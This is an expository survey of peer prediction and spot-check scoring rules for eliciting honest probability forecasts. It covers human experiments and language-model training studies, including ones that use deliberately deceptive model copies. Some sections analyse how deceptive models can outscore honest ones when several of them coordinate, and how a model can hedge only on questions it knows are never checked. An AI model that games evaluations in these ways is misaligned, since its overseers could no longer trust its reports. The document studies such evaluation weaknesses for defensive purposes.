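Waggoner and Chen prove that every payment rule with a finite set of possible answers has an equilibrium in which people ignore their private information. Without private information, people play an ordinary game in which each person picks an answer and gets a payment. John Nash proved that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium, possibly one in which people choose at random. If people who do have private information ignore it and play that equilibrium, nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

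The evaluator can still try to set payments so that people earn less in these equilibria than by being honest. In 2009, Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings proposed doing this by paying people the most when they agree with most of the others but not all of them. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, give an example with four participants. If all four always give the same answer, each earns 0.15 per round, compared with an expected 0.50 for honesty. Another rule removes the equilibria in which everybody gives the same answer, but it leaves equilibria in which three people always give one answer and the fourth always gives the other.

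Such a rule needs several participants. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier result by Jurca and Faltings for two people answering a single yes-or-no question. If the payment depends only on their answers and makes honesty an equilibrium, some uninformative equilibrium always pays more than honesty.

### Comparing answers across many questions

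With several questions, the evaluator can subtract the agreement that would occur anyway. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh introduced this idea in 2013 for yes-or-no answers, and Shnayder and colleagues extended it to questions with more options. Two forecasters get 1 point if they agree on a shared question, and lose 1 point if one forecaster's answer to a second question matches the other's answer to a third. The forecasters don't know in advance which questions the evaluator will use for each comparison.

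The two honest models' answers match 68 percent of the time on the same question and 50 percent of the time on different questions, so their average score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If both models always answer "yes", their answers always match in both cases and their score is 0.

Another family of payments uses mutual information, which measures how much one report reveals about another. For each pair of answers a and b, it takes the probability that they occur together, P(a, b), and adds up

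P(a, b) · ln[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

The mutual information between the honest models' reports is 0.68 × ln(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × ln(0.32/0.5), or about 0.066 nats (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural). Shnayder and colleagues describe a framework by Kong and Schoenebeck that derives several peer prediction methods from measures of this kind. Its main advantage is that a forecaster can never raise the mutual information by discarding information or adding random noise.

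The table shows each model's average score per question. The "shared feature" is a property of the question that both models can detect, such as whether it has an even number of letters. We assume that half the questions have this feature and that it is unrelated to the answers.

| How the two models answer | Paying for agreement | Agreement minus the baseline | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
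| Both honestly | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.066 |
| Both always "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both the opposite of what they believe | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.066 |
| Both by the shared feature | 1 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| One honestly, one by the shared feature | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The newer payment rules no longer reward constant answers, such as always reporting 0.5. But people who all reverse their answers still earn as much as they would by being honest. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that for any nontrivial payment rule and any way of swapping the labels, there is a setting in which people who agree to swap them earn at least as much as honest people. They consider such agreements unlikely because the agreements would take extreme coordination.

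Mutual information also has a more practical weakness with probability reports. Suppose a model reports 0.55 whenever it believes 0.8, and 0.45 whenever it believes 0.2. Its reports carry exactly as much information as before, so it still scores 0.066 without its peer's cooperation. Mutual information therefore penalizes complete hedging but not this kind of partial hedging.

Paying for agreement above a baseline can reward people for merging neighboring answers when the answers are ordered. If two people grade essays from 1 to 5, a 2 from one makes a 1 or a 3 from the other more likely, so both can earn more by agreeing to treat neighboring grades as the same. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 student assessments from online courses for the condition that rules this out. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Probabilities are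 ordered too, so the same payment could encourage forecasters to merge 0.6 with 0.7.

The Correlated Agreement rule rewards any pair of answers that occur together more often than chance would predict. No strategy scores higher than answering honestly, and ignoring the question scores strictly lower. However, some less precise ways of answering may score just as high as honesty.

### Why a cheap shared signal can pay better

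If both models base their answers on the shared feature, they earn 0.693 under mutual information, more than ten times the reward for honest answers. This is also an equilibrium, because a model earns zero if it alone switches to honest answers. Shnayder and colleagues prove their guarantees for forecasters who see only one signal per question, so the guarantees don't cover this case.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that this assumption rarely holds. Every student grading an essay can quickly see its length, formatting and grammatical errors. They prove that a payment rule that uses only the reports, without knowledge of how people's information is related, cannot guarantee that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium for everyone.

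The proof compares two patterns of agreement that the rule could elicit from people. If one pays better, the evaluator can't rule out that it comes from an irrelevant feature while the other comes from careful, honest work, in which case honesty pays less. If all patterns pay the same, honesty still doesn't pay best, and honest people end up worse off if careful work takes more effort.

An evaluator needs outside information, such as spot checks against trusted evaluations, to identify the right pattern of agreement. Lowering the score for perfect agreement would help with these two models, but on easy questions honest forecasters may agree perfectly while an irrelevant feature produces weaker agreement, and the new rule would then score the feature higher.

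### What people did in experiments

Theory can't predict which equilibrium people will choose. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao and colleagues recruited over 3,000 people online to play a Halloween game. The game had two types of house, each with a different mix of two candies. Each player in a group of three or four secretly received one candy from the same house and reported its kind to a clown, who paid players by comparing their reports. They played for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of earlier reports, but could not talk to each other.

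In one example payment scheme, honest players would earn 0.91 per round on average, while a group that always named the same candy would earn 1.20 or 1.50. When uninformative equilibria paid more, most players coordinated on one. When the researchers changed the payments so that identical claims paid less or were no longer an equilibrium, players mostly stopped making them but still didn't become honest. In a separate condition without peer prediction, most players were consistently truthful.

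Lehmann points out that this design made coordination easy, because the game was simple and players had many rounds to learn. Telling the truth also took no effort, which favored the condition without peer prediction. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can weaken existing honesty, but not that it would do worse than fixed pay when honest answers require work.

Other studies had better results. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets on an online polling platform and found that peer prediction could perform similarly. In a 2012 survey by Leslie John and colleagues, psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the survey used the Bayesian Truth Serum.

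Lehmann also describes experiments by Ray Weaver and Drazen Prelec in which people said how much of their earnings they would donate. Those who would really have to pay gave 44 percent. Those answering hypothetically said 77 percent, but this fell to 47 percent when the researchers used the truth serum and told them that honest answers would earn the most. Because participants in most such studies never learn how the score works, Lehmann treats the results as evidence for the effect of the announcement, which might work even without the score. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people who saw only their scores, without this announcement, still became more accurate over time, which is some evidence that the score itself has an effect.

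The strongest result for forecasting comes from a 2021 trial by Ezra Karger and colleagues. They gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks and told one group that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. This group was significantly more accurate than people without such incentives, and about as accurate as people scored against real outcomes. But the superforecasters weren't trying to match the participants, and participants may have regarded their forecasts as a close substitute for the truth. The trial is weaker evidence about whether two ordinary groups would stay honest if each had to predict the other's forecasts.

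After reviewing more than 25 methods, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too limited and weak to recommend them yet. Most are so complicated that participants can't understand how their answers affect their pay.

### Using peer prediction to train language models

Complicated rules are less of an obstacle for language models, because training can push a model towards a reward without anyone explaining it. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction for this purpose. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read receives

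ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer).

The evaluator sums this score over all pairs of participants and all experts. If the two models from the earlier example were the participants and the expert knew the correct probabilities, the score would be ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.307 when the models agreed and ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.446 when they disagreed. The average is 0.066, as before, so the method estimates mutual information. It also works with long written answers, which rarely match word for word.

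In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used peer prediction scores to select 120,000 pairs of answers, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. Four copies of the same Llama model, one of which was told to deceive, were the participants that wrote the answers. The expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on these pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy without using the correct answers. It also worked better than training on ratings from a language model that judged the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

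Qiu and colleagues also found that a smaller expert often worked better with strong participants. In one test, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question. With an expert of 0.36 billion parameters, the honest copy scored higher on 78.5 percent of questions when both copies had 7 billion parameters, but on only 54.1 percent when they were the same size as the expert. They argue that a weak expert can work out less of the answer alone than a strong one, so it depends more on what it reads and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

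The pattern has exceptions. A 3-billion-parameter expert favored the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on only 44.3 percent of questions, which is worse than chance. A 7-billion-parameter expert favored the honest copy of a much smaller model on 80.6 percent of questions.

Another test measured how well the scores predicted whether individual answers were correct. These are the correlations for experts and judges of different sizes:

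| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with right-or-wrong labels tend to be low. When they instead compared average scores with average accuracy in each subject area, the correlation was 0.50. It was 0.80 for mathematics, almost zero for the humanities, and −0.56 for general knowledge. A strong expert's greater independence could make the scores uninformative, but it doesn't obviously explain the negative values in the table, which mean that incorrect answers tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing an expert by testing several on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method needs some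 labels in practice.

### The assumptions behind the honesty guarantee

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under their scoring method, and that no equilibrium gives any participant a higher score. This is compatible with the result by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, because the proof assumes that each participant has only a single private answer to report or distort, with no irrelevant feature that participants could also use to coordinate.

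The proof also assumes a common prior, meaning all participants and experts start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. Qiu and colleagues call this unrealistic for models trained on different data. A second theorem replaces this assumption with a large, varied group whose prior beliefs come from the same population. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium: if everyone else is honest, a participant can gain at most a small amount ε by being dishonest.

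The theorem may apply only to very large groups. The required size depends on how much one answer can change the probability of another and how much people's priors differ. Suppose one answer changes the log probability of another by at most 0.45, as in the example with two models, and priors differ by at most 0.1 on the same scale. The theorem's formula then requires about 690 participants and as many experts to keep ε at 0.05 with 95 percent probability. Even that ε is close to the 0.066 earned by answering honestly. These numbers are sufficient, but fewer may work in practice. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

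Neither theorem covers groups that coordinate. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher when one of the four participants was deceptive, but deceptive ones scored higher when two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. All the deceptive copies in this test followed similar instructions, so they resembled each other without coordinating.

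An answer that says nothing useful should earn little under Qiu and colleagues' score, which gives a model a reason to commit to an answer when it has evidence. But they tested deception and correctness and didn't ask the models for probabilities, so their results don't show whether the score would produce calibrated ones.

### Training on a group's final answer

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, use a similar quantity in a different way. Several models answer a question in turn, each after reading the earlier answers. The last answer serves as the group's answer. Each earlier model then estimates how much its own answer raises the probability of the last one, using the same difference of logarithms, r. The method trains the model on its own answer, with a weight of

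1 / (1 + e^(r/3)).

An answer with r = 3 gets a weight of 0.27, and one with r = −3 gets 0.73. The models therefore change less when their answers already predict the group's answer well. The order of the models changes between rounds of training, so each can go last.

After five rounds, accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points across three small models from different companies. Feng and colleagues report that ordinary self-training and majority voting don't explain these gains, which tended to level off with more rounds.

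The models aren't trained to increase r, which only sets the size of each update. This therefore isn't peer prediction in the sense of rewarding forecasters for honest reports, and nothing guarantees that honest reporting is an equilibrium. As with the training on majority votes described earlier, the results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the models' confidence became more reliable.

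### What shared training data does to the scores

The example with two models assumed that their errors were independent, so the truth was the only reason their answers would agree more often than chance. But language models often learn from the same web pages and books, and developers may train one model on another's output. Two models may therefore share a misconception and give the same wrong answer without coordinating.

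Suppose that on a random half of the questions, shared training makes the second model give the same answer as the first, right or wrong. Each model is still right 80 percent of the time, but they now agree on 84 percent of questions instead of 68 percent, and their mutual information rises from 0.066 to 0.253. If they share every error, it reaches 0.693, the same as when both models base their answers on the same irrelevant feature.

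An evaluator who compares models by these scores can easily prefer the less accurate ones. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, score 0.222, which is lower than the score of the pair with 80 percent accuracy and partly shared errors.

A model that has learned to avoid a common misconception will disagree with its peers on exactly the questions where it is more accurate than they are. If the score rewards agreement, the model can do better by repeating the misconception, like the player who types "lynx" instead of "Iberian lynx".

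Using models from different developers may reduce shared errors. Feng and colleagues chose different model families for this reason, citing earlier work in which similarity between models limited how much they could improve by checking each other. Qiu and colleagues repeated their deception tests with models from three families and again found that weaker experts often worked better, so their results don't depend entirely on using copies of one model. But different developers can still train on the same mistaken sources. An evaluator can measure how often two models agree from their answers alone, but needs the correct answers to at least some questions to find out how often they agree on the right answer.

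## How many ground-truth labels does it take to make hedging costly?

An evaluator who can find out the true answers to some of the questions can use a spot check, which is simpler than comparing forecasters with each other. The evaluator asks for forecasts on every question, then looks up the answers to a small random sample and scores only the forecasts on those questions. A teacher does the same by regrading a few of the essays that students have graded for each other.

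Suppose the evaluator checks a share π of the questions and gives every unchecked question a loss of zero. A forecaster who believes p and reports q then has an expected Brier loss of

π[p(1 − p) + (q − p)²].

The check rate π multiplies the whole expression, so honesty stays strictly optimal for any π above zero, even if the evaluator checks only one question in a thousand. But the expected penalty for reporting 0.5 instead of the true belief p shrinks to π(p − 0.5)². At a belief of 0.9 and a check rate of 5 percent, that penalty is 0.008, compared with 0.16 if every question were checked.

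The same condition appears in research on decision markets, where forecasters predict what would happen under each of several possible actions and the organizer then takes one. Only the forecasts about that action resolve. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) cites a 2011 theorem by Yiling Chen and colleagues that such a market is strictly proper if and only if the organizer chooses at random and gives every action some chance of being chosen.

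### When something else rewards the hedge

A tiny check rate is enough only if nothing else depends on the report, and in training something else usually does. Suppose a developer adds a consistency penalty equal to 0.1 times the difference between 1 and the sum of the probabilities a model gives to an event and its opposite. A model whose answers add up to 1.2 loses 0.02 per pair, or 0.01 per question, and can avoid the penalty by answering 0.5 to both.

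Let g be what a forecaster gains per question by reporting 0.5. The checks deter this only if π(p − 0.5)² is greater than g. With g = 0.01, the break-even check rates are:

| Belief p | Cost of hedging if every question is checked | Break-even check rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0025 | none is high enough |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 0.24 | 4% |

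Checking about 6 percent of forecasts against ground truth is enough to discourage hedging when the forecaster's belief is 0.9. At a belief of 0.6, the evaluator only breaks even by checking every forecast. A check rate that discourages hedging on confident forecasts can therefore fail to discourage it on weaker ones.

These rates also rule out only a full retreat to 0.5. The consistency penalty in the example falls in proportion to how far the answers move, so moving a fraction h of the way to 0.5 reduces it by gh. The expected loss from checked questions rises by πh²(p − 0.5)², which is very small for small moves. The best fraction is g / (2π(p − 0.5)²), up to a limit of 1. At the break-even rate, it is always one half, so a forecaster who believes 0.9 and faces a 6.25 percent check rate does best by reporting 0.7. The check rate must be at least 25 percent to keep the best report within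 0.05 of the belief, and even if the evaluator checks every question, the best report is 0.8875.

### Giving checked questions more weight

The evaluator can make up for rare checks by multiplying the loss on each checked question by a weight w, which raises the expected penalty for hedging to πw(p − 0.5)². With w = 1/π, the expected loss is the same as if the evaluator had checked every question. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a similar correction, which uses the probability of the chosen action to give forecasters the same expected payoff as if every market resolved. A larger weight can deter hedging even when the forecaster's belief is 0.6.

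The weight adds no information, though. Suppose the evaluator checks 50 of 1,000 questions, each with a believed probability of 0.6, and multiplies the losses by 20. If the beliefs are accurate, a forecaster who always reports 0.5 will still beat an honest one about 23 percent of the time, whatever the weight. If the evaluator checked all 1,000, the chance would be under 0.1 percent.

Individual losses also become much larger. An honest report of 0.9 on an event that doesn't happen now has a loss of 16.2 instead of 0.81. In training, the weight also multiplies the gradient, so each checked question has 20 times the effect on the model, even if its label is wrong.

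The size of the stakes matters when the people being scored are human. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that harsh punishments can motivate effort when only a few tasks are checked, but that payments can't be negative in most real applications. Large bonuses avoid negative payments but give a risk-averse person more reason to hedge. Paying in chances of winning a fixed prize removes that reason but limits how much each checked task can count, since no chance can exceed 100 percent.

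*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies how risk aversion affects people who label data for language models. In their model, a company examines n of an annotator's answers and pays a bonus if they pass a test. If the annotator is risk-neutral, one examined answer is enough. If the annotator is risk-averse, the company does worse than it would if it could observe effort directly, and the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Examining 1,000 answers instead of 10 reduces the shortfall by a factor of roughly 17.

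### Which questions the evaluator checks

Forecasters may know the check rate, but they must not be able to tell which questions the evaluator will check. Suppose the evaluator checks 10 percent of questions overall, but a forecaster can tell that half of them have an 18 percent chance of being checked and the other half have a 2 percent chance. At a belief of 0.9, the expected penalty for hedging is 0.029 in the first half and 0.003 in the second. With g = 0.01, the forecaster hedges fully on the second half, which a uniform 10 percent rate would have prevented.

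The simplest safeguard is to draw the questions to be checked after all the reports are in. Companies that buy labels often choose them beforehand instead, mixing in "golden questions" whose answers they already know. Liu and colleagues conclude that these should have highly certain answers and look like the ordinary questions. In their experiments with paid online participants, golden questions chosen this way were better than instructed manipulation checks, a traditional survey technique, at revealing how carefully people worked. It is hard to make golden questions look like the others when labels exist only for some kinds of question.

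The chance that a forecast is checked must not depend on the answer either. Suppose an evaluator obtains labels for 10 percent of the programs that contain a security flaw but only 5 percent of those that don't, because a discovered flaw is easier to confirm than the absence of one. A forecaster who believes a program has a 0.5 chance of being flawed then does best by reporting 0.67, the expected share of flawed programs among the checked ones.

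Letting the check rate depend on the report is also risky, because it can reward hedging. An evaluator might check 10 percent of confident forecasts but only 2 percent of reports near 0.5, thinking that confident forecasts deserve more scrutiny. A forecaster who believes 0.9 then expects a loss of 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 for reporting 0.9 and 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 for reporting 0.5. Dividing each checked loss by the check rate for that report restores the usual expected losses of 0.09 and 0.25.

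Report-dependent checks can still save labels if they are designed carefully. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) study students who grade an assignment as good or bad. Reading the assignment takes effort, and a student earns a reward only if a teaching assistant also grades it and the two grades match.

In one of their examples, 80 percent of assignments are good, students and assistants each judge correctly 90 percent of the time, and the reward for a match is worth 25 times the effort of reading. A student who reads the assignment matches the assistant 82 percent of the time, while one who writes "good" without reading matches 74 percent of the time. Reading raises the chance of a match by 8 percentage points, so with a fixed check rate the assistant has to grade half the assignments to make reading worthwhile.

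The best report-dependent rule checks about 10 percent of the students who report "good" and 29 percent of those who report "bad". Students earn only when checked, so the higher rate makes up for the lower chance that the rarer grade matches, and always writing "good" becomes less attractive. With three students per assignment, the assistant grades only 18 percent of assignments. Keeping the figure that low requires sometimes using the assistant's grade to check one student but not another who graded the same assignment. Zarkoob and colleagues prove that using it to check every student who graded the assignment would increase the total work.

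### Do spot checks work better with peer prediction?

An evaluator who checks only a few questions could use peer prediction on the rest instead of paying a fixed amount for them. Gao and colleagues compare these options in the second half of their 2016 paper on limited access to ground truth. They found that peer prediction increases the number of checks needed, although they had expected it to reduce that number by adding a second source of information.

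Suppose, for example, that the two models from the previous section are each right 80 percent of the time, and that the effort of honest work reduces each model's payoff by 0.03 per question. Both can also see an irrelevant feature of the question without any effort. The evaluator scores checked questions by agreement with the true answer minus the agreement expected by chance. On average, an honest model scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30 on a checked question, and one that follows the feature scores 0.

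If unchecked questions earn a fixed reward, honest work is worthwhile when 0.30π is more than 0.03, so the evaluator has to check more than 10 percent of questions, whatever the other model does.

If the evaluator instead pays for agreement between the models on unchecked questions, again minus the chance level, two honest models earn 0.18 on each of those and two that follow the feature earn 0.50. Honest work pays both of them better only if

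0.30π + 0.18(1 − π) − 0.03 > 0.50(1 − π),

which requires checking more than 56 percent of questions. If the evaluator wants to make a single model abandon the feature while the other still follows it, the rate has to be above 66 percent.

Gao and colleagues give a general condition for this result. Suppose that honest reporting takes no effort and the evaluator checks nothing. If everyone following the low-effort signal is then an equilibrium that leaves everyone at least as well off as honesty and someone better off, adding peer prediction never lowers the required check rate. Under natural assumptions, they show that the condition holds for every peer prediction method they knew of that works without knowing how people's information is related. This is because peer prediction can only motivate people as a group. Under a fixed payment, only the checks affect each person's incentives, while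 peer prediction also pays people to stay with the group, so the checks have to outweigh that payment too.

There is little evidence from practice. A peer grading system with fixed rewards for unchecked work ran for three years in a large class, and its designers, including two of the 2016 paper's three authors, judged it effective. However, Lehmann describes a 2020 experiment on long-term forecasting in which one treatment combined proper scoring with the Correlated Agreement rule, and concludes that the experiment provided no convincing evidence for peer prediction.

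### How many checks is a peer method worth?

Xu and colleagues set out to refute, or at least qualify, the 2016 paper's subtitle, "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". They propose a measure called Spot Check Equivalence, which compares a peer prediction method with spot checks that get people to the same level of effort for the same total payment. A value of 0.5 means that the method is as good as checking half the tasks, while 0 means that it is no better than having no access to the answers.

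They estimated this by simulating 50 workers and 500 tasks, with four possible answers per task and five workers answering each one. The error rates came from a real crowdsourcing project, in which workers were right between 67 and 87 percent of the time, depending on the true answer. Workers who made no effort answered at random. At an effort level of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, simple output agreement did better than checking 60 percent of tasks, while Correlated Agreement and two mutual information methods did slightly worse than checking half.

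The value depended heavily on the setting. When everyone made little effort, peer methods were worth few checks, because each worker's score depended on other workers' noisy answers. The mutual information methods improved when each worker did more tasks, which made the pattern of agreement easier to estimate. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) also found in simulations that a method can motivate people with smaller payments if its scores respond strongly to effort, relative to their random variation.

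Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement with the 2016 paper to differences in the models. In their simulations, workers compete in a tournament for payments that depend on rank, which usually takes less money to motivate people than adding up a payment for each task. The 2016 paper also holds the reward for a checked task fixed. Doubling that reward would halve the required check rate, so the rate alone is a poor measure of how good a method is. Workers who make no effort all see the same signal in the 2016 model, but in the simulations they answer independently.

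This last difference probably matters most for evaluating language models, because when models trained on similar data answer carelessly, their answers are unlikely to be independent. Xu and colleagues regard signals that take little effort to observe as potentially a very strong objection to peer prediction. They give the example of people who label a language model's answers and find it easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

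The simulations also assume that workers report what they see and choose only how much effort to make. Output agreement does well under that assumption, even though it pays the most for identical answers. A high equivalence therefore shows that a method can measure effort among honest workers, but not that it would stop a forecaster from hedging.

Some methods use peers to reduce the number of trusted labels needed. In 2015, Luca de Alfaro and colleagues proposed a scheme in which trusted graders check only the students at the top of a tree, and each layer below is scored against the layer above. The students at the top do best by being honest, which gives the next layer a reason to be honest, and so on down the tree. Gao and colleagues point out that this works only if all the students know which layer they are in.

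### Wrong labels teach hedging

So far, the labels have been correct. Suppose instead that each label is wrong with probability e, regardless of the true answer. A forecaster who believes p should expect a positive label with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e.

This report has the best expected score. If p is not 0.5 and no more than half the labels are wrong, it is closer to 0.5 than p is. At e = 0.1, a belief of 0.9 becomes a report of 0.82. A forecaster scored on noisy labels therefore learns to hedge, and more checks with equally noisy labels reinforce the hedging. A model trained on such labels can be perfectly calibrated to them but underconfident about the true outcomes.

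Noise also multiplies the penalty for hedging all the way to 0.5 by (1 − 2e)². The last column of the table again assumes a gain of 0.01 from reporting 0.5.

| Label error rate | Best report at belief 0.9 | Extra loss from reporting 0.5 | Break-even check rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.160 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.130 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.102 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.058 | 17% |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.026 | 39% |
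| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.006 | none is high enough |

When the two kinds of error have different rates, the distortion can move a report away from 0.5. If reviewers miss 30 percent of security flaws but never raise a false alarm, a belief of 0.9 becomes a report of 0.63, and a belief of 0.5 becomes a report of 0.35.

### Correcting the score for label errors

If the evaluator knows the error rates, a different score can undo the distortion. Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, build on a method for training classifiers with noisy labels. Let e₁ be the chance that the label is 0 when the truth is 1, and e₀ the chance that it is 1 when the truth is 0. If S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) are the ordinary scores for the two outcomes, the corrected scores are

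R(q, 1) = [(1 − e₀)·S(q, 1) − e₁·S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

R(q, 0) = [(1 − e₁)·S(q, 0) − e₀·S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

For a report of 0.9 and error rates of 0.1, the ordinary Brier losses are 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The corrected losses are −0.09 for a positive label and 0.91 for a negative one. If the event happened, the label is positive 90 percent of the time, and the average corrected loss is 0.9 × (−0.09) + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.01. If it didn't happen, the average is 0.81. On average, the forecaster gets the same loss as with the true outcome, so the best report is 0.9 again.

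This requires the label errors to be independent of what the forecaster knows, given the true answer. It also increases the variance of the loss. For an honest report of 0.9, the variance is about 2.6 times as large with error rates of 0.1 as with correct labels, and about 68 times as large with error rates of 0.4. At error rates of 0.5, the labels contain no information and the formulas divide by zero.

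### Estimating the error rates from other forecasters

Liu and colleagues also use the correction when there are no labels. For each question, they pick another forecaster at random and use that person's probability to draw a yes-or-no answer, so a forecast of 0.7 becomes a "yes" 70 percent of the time. This answer serves as the noisy label, and the evaluator can estimate its error rates from how often other forecasters agree.

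Suppose the true answer is "yes" for a share P of the questions. Let x be the chance that a randomly chosen forecaster's answer is "yes" when the truth is "yes", and z the chance when the truth is "no". If forecasters' errors are independent, the chances that one, two or three of them all answer "yes" are

Px + (1 − P)z, Px² + (1 − P)z², and Px³ + (1 − P)z³.

The evaluator can measure all three from the reports and solve for P, x and z. If the three frequencies are 0.62, 0.46 and 0.3608, one solution is that 70 percent of the true answers are "yes" and the forecasters are right 80 percent of the time. Another is that 30 percent are "yes" and the forecasters are wrong 80 percent of the time. Asking a fourth forecaster doesn't help, because Liu and colleagues prove that the higher-order frequencies follow from the first three.

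The evaluator therefore also needs to know whether "yes" or "no" is the more common true answer. The method fails if they are equally common. For such cases, Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, suggest adding some questions with known answers so that one answer becomes more common.

With enough questions and forecasters, honesty is then the best strategy whatever the others do, as long as their reports contain some information about the truth. If they contain none, for instance because everyone else always reports 0.5, the method gives every report a reward of zero. This guarantee is stronger than most peer prediction methods offer, but it assumes that the questions are similar and that each forecaster uses the same strategy on every question. Zarkoob and colleagues consider the last assumption critical, because a student normally makes a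 new decision for each assignment.

The assumption of independent errors matters even more for language models. If all the other forecasters follow the same irrelevant feature, they always agree, and the equations give error rates of zero. The method then treats the feature as the outcome, so a forecaster scores best by confidently predicting the feature.

### Results on human forecasts

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human predictions. Seven came from two large geopolitical forecasting projects, and the other seven from studies in which students and lab members answered questions about state capitals, the prices of artworks and general trivia. The researchers knew the true answers, so they could compare each person's corrected score with the score calculated from those answers.

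Across the data sets, the corrected Brier score rose by about 0.74 for each point of the real score and would have been close to zero for a perfect forecaster, so it somewhat overstated people's accuracy. The correlation between the two scores was above 0.8 within 9 of the 14 data sets, a higher count than for any of the four other peer methods compared. About 40 percent of the people the method placed in the top 10 percent belonged there.

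These conditions were favorable, since the average question had at least 18 answers and the majority was right on 86 to 96 percent of questions in the geopolitical sets. When the researchers kept only four or five predictions per question, the correlations fell. With that few predictions, a simpler method that scores each forecast against an adjusted average of all the forecasts produced more of the very high correlations. The forecasters weren't paid based on these scores, so the results show how well the method measures accuracy, not whether it would keep people honest.

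An evaluator who can obtain some correct labels can use them to estimate the error rates instead of relying on agreement. Suppose a developer has thousands of cheap labels, 10 percent of which are wrong, and pays experts to find the true answers for a random 100 of them. The estimated error rate will typically be off by about 3 percentage points. If the developer uses this estimate to correct the score, a model whose confidence is 0.9 does best by reporting between about 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.82 if the developer ignores the errors.

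## Do a few labels stop hedging on the questions that have none?

A random spot check discourages hedging on every question because the evaluator might look up the answer to any of them. But developers often can't choose which questions have known answers. They have labels for school mathematics, past events, and claims that someone can check in a few minutes. Nobody can supply labels for some harder questions, and labels for the others are expensive. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) puts the cost of creating 398 questions for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at around $120,000, or about $300 each.

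### When a whole kind of question has no labels

Suppose a developer trains a model on 500 school mathematics problems with labels and 500 research claims without them, and the model believes 0.9 on every question. The developer computes the Brier score on the mathematics. All 1,000 questions also carry a consistency penalty, which costs an honest model 0.01 per question and a model that answers 0.5 nothing. These are the average losses:

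| How the model reports | Loss on mathematics | Loss on research claims |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly on everything | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Honestly on mathematics, 0.5 on research claims | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 on everything | 0.25 | 0 |

Half of the questions have labels, but those labels don't reward honest answers on the research claims, so the model does best by hedging on those claims only. Giving the labels more weight doesn't help, since no research claim is ever scored. Random checks on only 10 percent of the 1,000 questions would discourage hedging more, because by answering 0.5 the model would then lose an expected 0.016 per question and gain 0.01.

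Without the consistency penalty, the first two rows tie, so the model still has no reason to be honest about the research claims.

To hedge only on the questions without labels, a model must be able to recognize them, but the topic and wording usually make that easy. Training that makes a model honest about mathematics may still generalize to research claims, because the same weights produce both sets of answers. The scoring rule doesn't guarantee this, so developers have to test it by experiment.

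### Training a model against a bettor

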